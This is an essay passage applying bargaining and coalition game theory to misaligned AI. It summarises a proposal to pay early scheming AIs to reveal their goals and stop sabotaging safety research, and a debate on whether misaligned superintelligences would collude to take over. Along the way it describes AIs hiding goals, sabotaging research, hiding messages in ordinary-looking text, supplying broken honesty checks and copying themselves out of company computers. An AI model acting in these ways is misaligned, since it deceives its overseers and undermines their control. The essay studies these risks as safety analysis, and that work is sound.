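The Spanish later broke the treaties they had made with their allies, although Tlaxcala kept some of its privileges. A powerful AI system, or the group controlling it, could also break its agreements. In the two-member example, A would leave the alliance for a payment of slightly more than 1. If A thinks the offerer has only a one in four chance of paying, the offerer must promise more than 4. An offerer that doesn't intend to pay loses nothing by promising more, so a large promise doesn't prove good faith.

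Payments that arrive immediately avoid this problem. Park and Tegmark mention companies offering AI specialists salaries of US$900,000 a year, and count well-paid specialists who automate other people's work as a mild kind of collaborationist. An employee can check each month that the money has arrived and leave if it stops. Useful AI products work similarly, since people benefit as they use them.

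People may still find it harder to refuse later. Park and Tegmark warn of a race to make people dependent on AI before they organise against it. In the terms of Segal's model, dependence lowers the reservation payoff, because someone who can no longer work or run a business without AI loses more by joining a boycott than someone who has just started using it.

### Offering a deal to one AI system

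People who want to restrain AI can also try to divide the other side. Park and Tegmark describe support for whistleblowers in AI companies as a way to do this. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offering a deal to an AI system itself.

The proposal concerns misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those its developers intended, and in particular "schemers", which hide their goals and act strategically to advance them. In Redwood Research's hypothetical example, a company in March 2028 has a scheming AI that is too weak to take over and instead quietly sabotages safety research. In December the company deploys a more capable AI that is also misaligned and eventually takes over.

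The earlier AI gains little from this, because the later one may have quite different goals. The company could have offered to pay the earlier AI to reveal that it was misaligned, end the sabotage, and report security weaknesses or any signals that AIs use to collude. The evidence might have persuaded the company not to deploy the later AI.

Without such a deal, the early AI has three main ways to influence the future, and Redwood Research considers all of them weak. Its successor might happen to share its goals. A successor that took over might reward it for its help, though the two can't agree on this in advance. Or it could secretly train its successor to share its goals, but its own developers failed to give it theirs, and it couldn't test the results openly. Humans have an advantage over the successor because they already exist and can negotiate with the early AI.

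Suppose control of the future is worth 100 to whoever gets it. Without a deal, humans have a 50% chance of staying in control, a later AI has a 49% chance of taking over, and the early AI has a 1% chance. If the early AI helps, the humans' chance rises to 80%. In return, they offer it x of the 100, which it receives only if they stay in control. The deal changes the humans' expected value from 50 to 0.8 × (100 − x), so they gain as long as x is less than 37.5.

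The AI can expect 1 if it refuses. What it demands depends on how likely it thinks humans are to keep their promise:

| Chance that humans will pay if they stay in control | Smallest share the AI would accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 12.5 |
| 3% | 42 |

A deal is possible in the first three rows. In the last, the AI demands more than humans would give. Redwood Research also says that a larger offer can compensate for doubt, but adds that an implausibly large one might seem suspicious.

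These numbers apply to an AI that wants as much of the future as it can get. Some AIs might want much less, such as money for a charitable cause or some assurance about their own well-being. They would accept a far smaller offer, even if they had a substantial chance of taking over.

### Making the promise believable

AI systems are not legal persons, so an AI can't sue a company that breaks its word. Redwood Research suggests setting up a foundation whose trustees would have a duty to look after the AI's interests. The company would donate money to the foundation for the benefit of a particular AI. That AI would then have to trust the trustees instead of the company.

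The trustees would invest most of the money and release it years later, once people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Because the AI would be paid only in a future where humans were still in control, it would have a reason to keep cooperating. This wouldn't work for an AI that cared only about the near future.

The AI takes a risk by negotiating. If it reveals its goals, the company can use the information against it, and the AI may not remember the conversation afterwards. Developers also give AIs false information, for instance to test how they behave, so an AI might mistake a genuine offer for another test. Redwood Research suggests a rule that a company must never lie in messages carrying a mark that only the company can produce.

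Redwood Research argues that humans should also build a record of keeping promises to AIs, starting with small deals they can settle immediately. Reputation works similarly in repeated dealings between people. An offerer that expects to need many informers has more reason to pay the first one.

### Other obstacles to a deal

Even a believable promise may not be enough. Both sides must gain from the deal, and the humans and the AI must be able to trust each other. A strength in one respect can offset a weakness in another, but the deal fails if any of these conditions is entirely unmet.

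The people negotiating may have no right to offer what the AI wants. A company can promise money or computing power, but not a share of humanity's future resources. A government might also object to a private company negotiating with an AI it knew to be hostile. The negotiators can still make smaller offers on their own. Involving a government would allow larger ones, but could take more time than the negotiators have.

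The period in which deals with an AI are both useful and feasible could be very short. While the AI is weak, its developers may be able to get what they need through supervision. If the next version is much more capable, a deal may require more than they can offer.

Humans might also prefer not to make a deal. A deal gives an early AI influence that later ones would otherwise have had, which would be a bad trade if the early AI had especially cruel goals. If an AI's wishes are so modest that humans could satisfy them with almost no effort or resources, it may be wrong to do so only in return for its help, but humans who satisfy them unconditionally have nothing left to bargain with.

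A company can check some kinds of help from an AI much more easily than others. The AI can demonstrate a security flaw immediately, so the company can pay for it right away. The quality of the AI's safety research is harder to judge. A promise never to attempt a takeover is the hardest to check, because an AI that plans to betray the company later could still behave well now.

It may be unclear who has made the promise, because an AI that agrees to a deal in one conversation may not know about it in another. Redwood Research thinks the best solution is probably to train the AI on documents about the deal. Some AIs might also falsely claim to be schemers, so payment should depend on evidence that the AI was really scheming and could really help.

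Redwood Research says its proposal is only an idea so far. It recommends testing deals on AI models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide their abilities, and keeping any promises made to the models. The language-model agents in the Risk-like game kept most of their agreements, but their goals came from the rules of the game, so their behavior doesn't establish whether such deals would work.

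### Would misaligned AIs side with one another?

An early schemer can negotiate only with humans, but if several advanced AIs exist at the same time, they could also negotiate with each other. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AIs gain control of the world and kill humanity. Vitalik Buterin replied that better defences could make this much harder. Commenters on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) debated whom such AIs would choose as allies.

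Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences (AIs far more capable than humans) would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains if there were no aligned one. A commenter called GideonF was less sure, because one of three such AIs might do better by helping humans defeat the other two in return for, say, 80% of the future than by splitting it three ways.

In cooperative game theory, neither humans nor AIs have the advantage here. Suppose humans and three AIs are competing for a future worth 100. Humans could defeat two of the AIs with the help of the third, but would lose to all three. If the AIs agree to take 33 each, humans can offer the first AI 80 and keep 20. The other two AIs can then offer it 90 and keep 5 each. Humans can respond by offering the second AI 60 and keeping 40, and so on.

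The core is empty, meaning that no division of the 100 is stable. Humans and any one AI would leave together unless the two of them already received the full 100. That can hold for every AI only if humans get everything, but then the three AIs would leave together. The outcome therefore depends on who can make offers quickly and who can make them binding.

Thane Ruthenis argued that humans can't verify or enforce a superintelligence's promises, so it would betray them once they were no longer useful. If they asked it for tools to check its honesty, it would supply tools that didn't work.

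*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* makes a related argument about speed, comparing humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they understand each other better and meet more often. When the tribe offers one of them a deal, the other finds out and makes a better offer, and the two divide the territory.

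The essay also describes more exotic ways AIs might cooperate. They might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' decisions without communicating. They might create a joint successor designed to pursue a mixture of their goals, so that none had to trust the others to share the gains. Or they might hide messages in ordinary-looking text. According to the essay, these possibilities are plausible, but faster communication would be enough.

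One reader replied that some AIs might be partly aligned with humanity and would naturally form an alliance around human interests. The fully misaligned ones might then form a rival alliance, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. The reply holds only if some AIs care about humans, and the essay assumes that none do.

Tom Davidson questioned the assumption that AIs would find one another more trustworthy. He argued that plotting to break the law and lie to humans would make them less credible as partners, and that revolutionaries have often turned on one another after winning. Humans can use courts and other institutions that they expect to keep. Finnveden answered that the AIs need not rely on promises, because they could try to ensure that each still had bargaining power after the takeover.

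### One informer might be enough

Davidson also pointed out that a single AI could expose all the others, which makes a conspiracy much easier to break than the three-member alliance, which survived one departure. Suppose each AI thinks that every other member has a 10% chance of informing on the group, independently of the rest. It would then put the chance that no other member informs at 81% in a group of three, but only 39% in a group of ten. Members who expect someone to inform have a reason to do it first, as in a cartel facing a leniency programme.

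The assumption that AI systems decide independently may not hold. Abram Demski noted in the same discussion that even hundreds of AI companies would use similar methods and data. If ten systems think alike, either all of them will inform or none will. If they are copies with the same goals, their interests may also coincide completely, like those of some players in Ali and Liu's model. Humans then could not reward one at the expense of another, and would have to offer enough to satisfy them all.

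Humans would also need to know whether the informer was telling the truth. Finnveden doubted that they could judge between rival claims from AIs much more capable than themselves. Davidson replied that some evidence might be simple, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of a company's computers. But he accepted that AIs might choose plots too complicated for an informer to explain.

Finnveden supported making offers to AIs but did not expect the offers to prevent a takeover reliably. He put the chance that humans would credibly offer a large share of future resources below 50%, even if doing so could prevent a takeover. Davidson answered that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement, and that an AI with modest wants would not need a large share. Finnveden agreed that this would be easier but thought it would be hard to give an AI lasting bargaining power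 without a government's help.

Redwood Research's optimism and Ruthenis's pessimism are partly compatible because they concern different AIs. Redwood Research has in mind an AI with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Humans can hold back its payment, investigate its conduct and refuse to pay if it cheats. They can't do any of this to an AI that has become stronger than they are, and it would have little reason to keep a promise to them. Such an AI might still use an offer from humans to bargain for a better one from its rivals.
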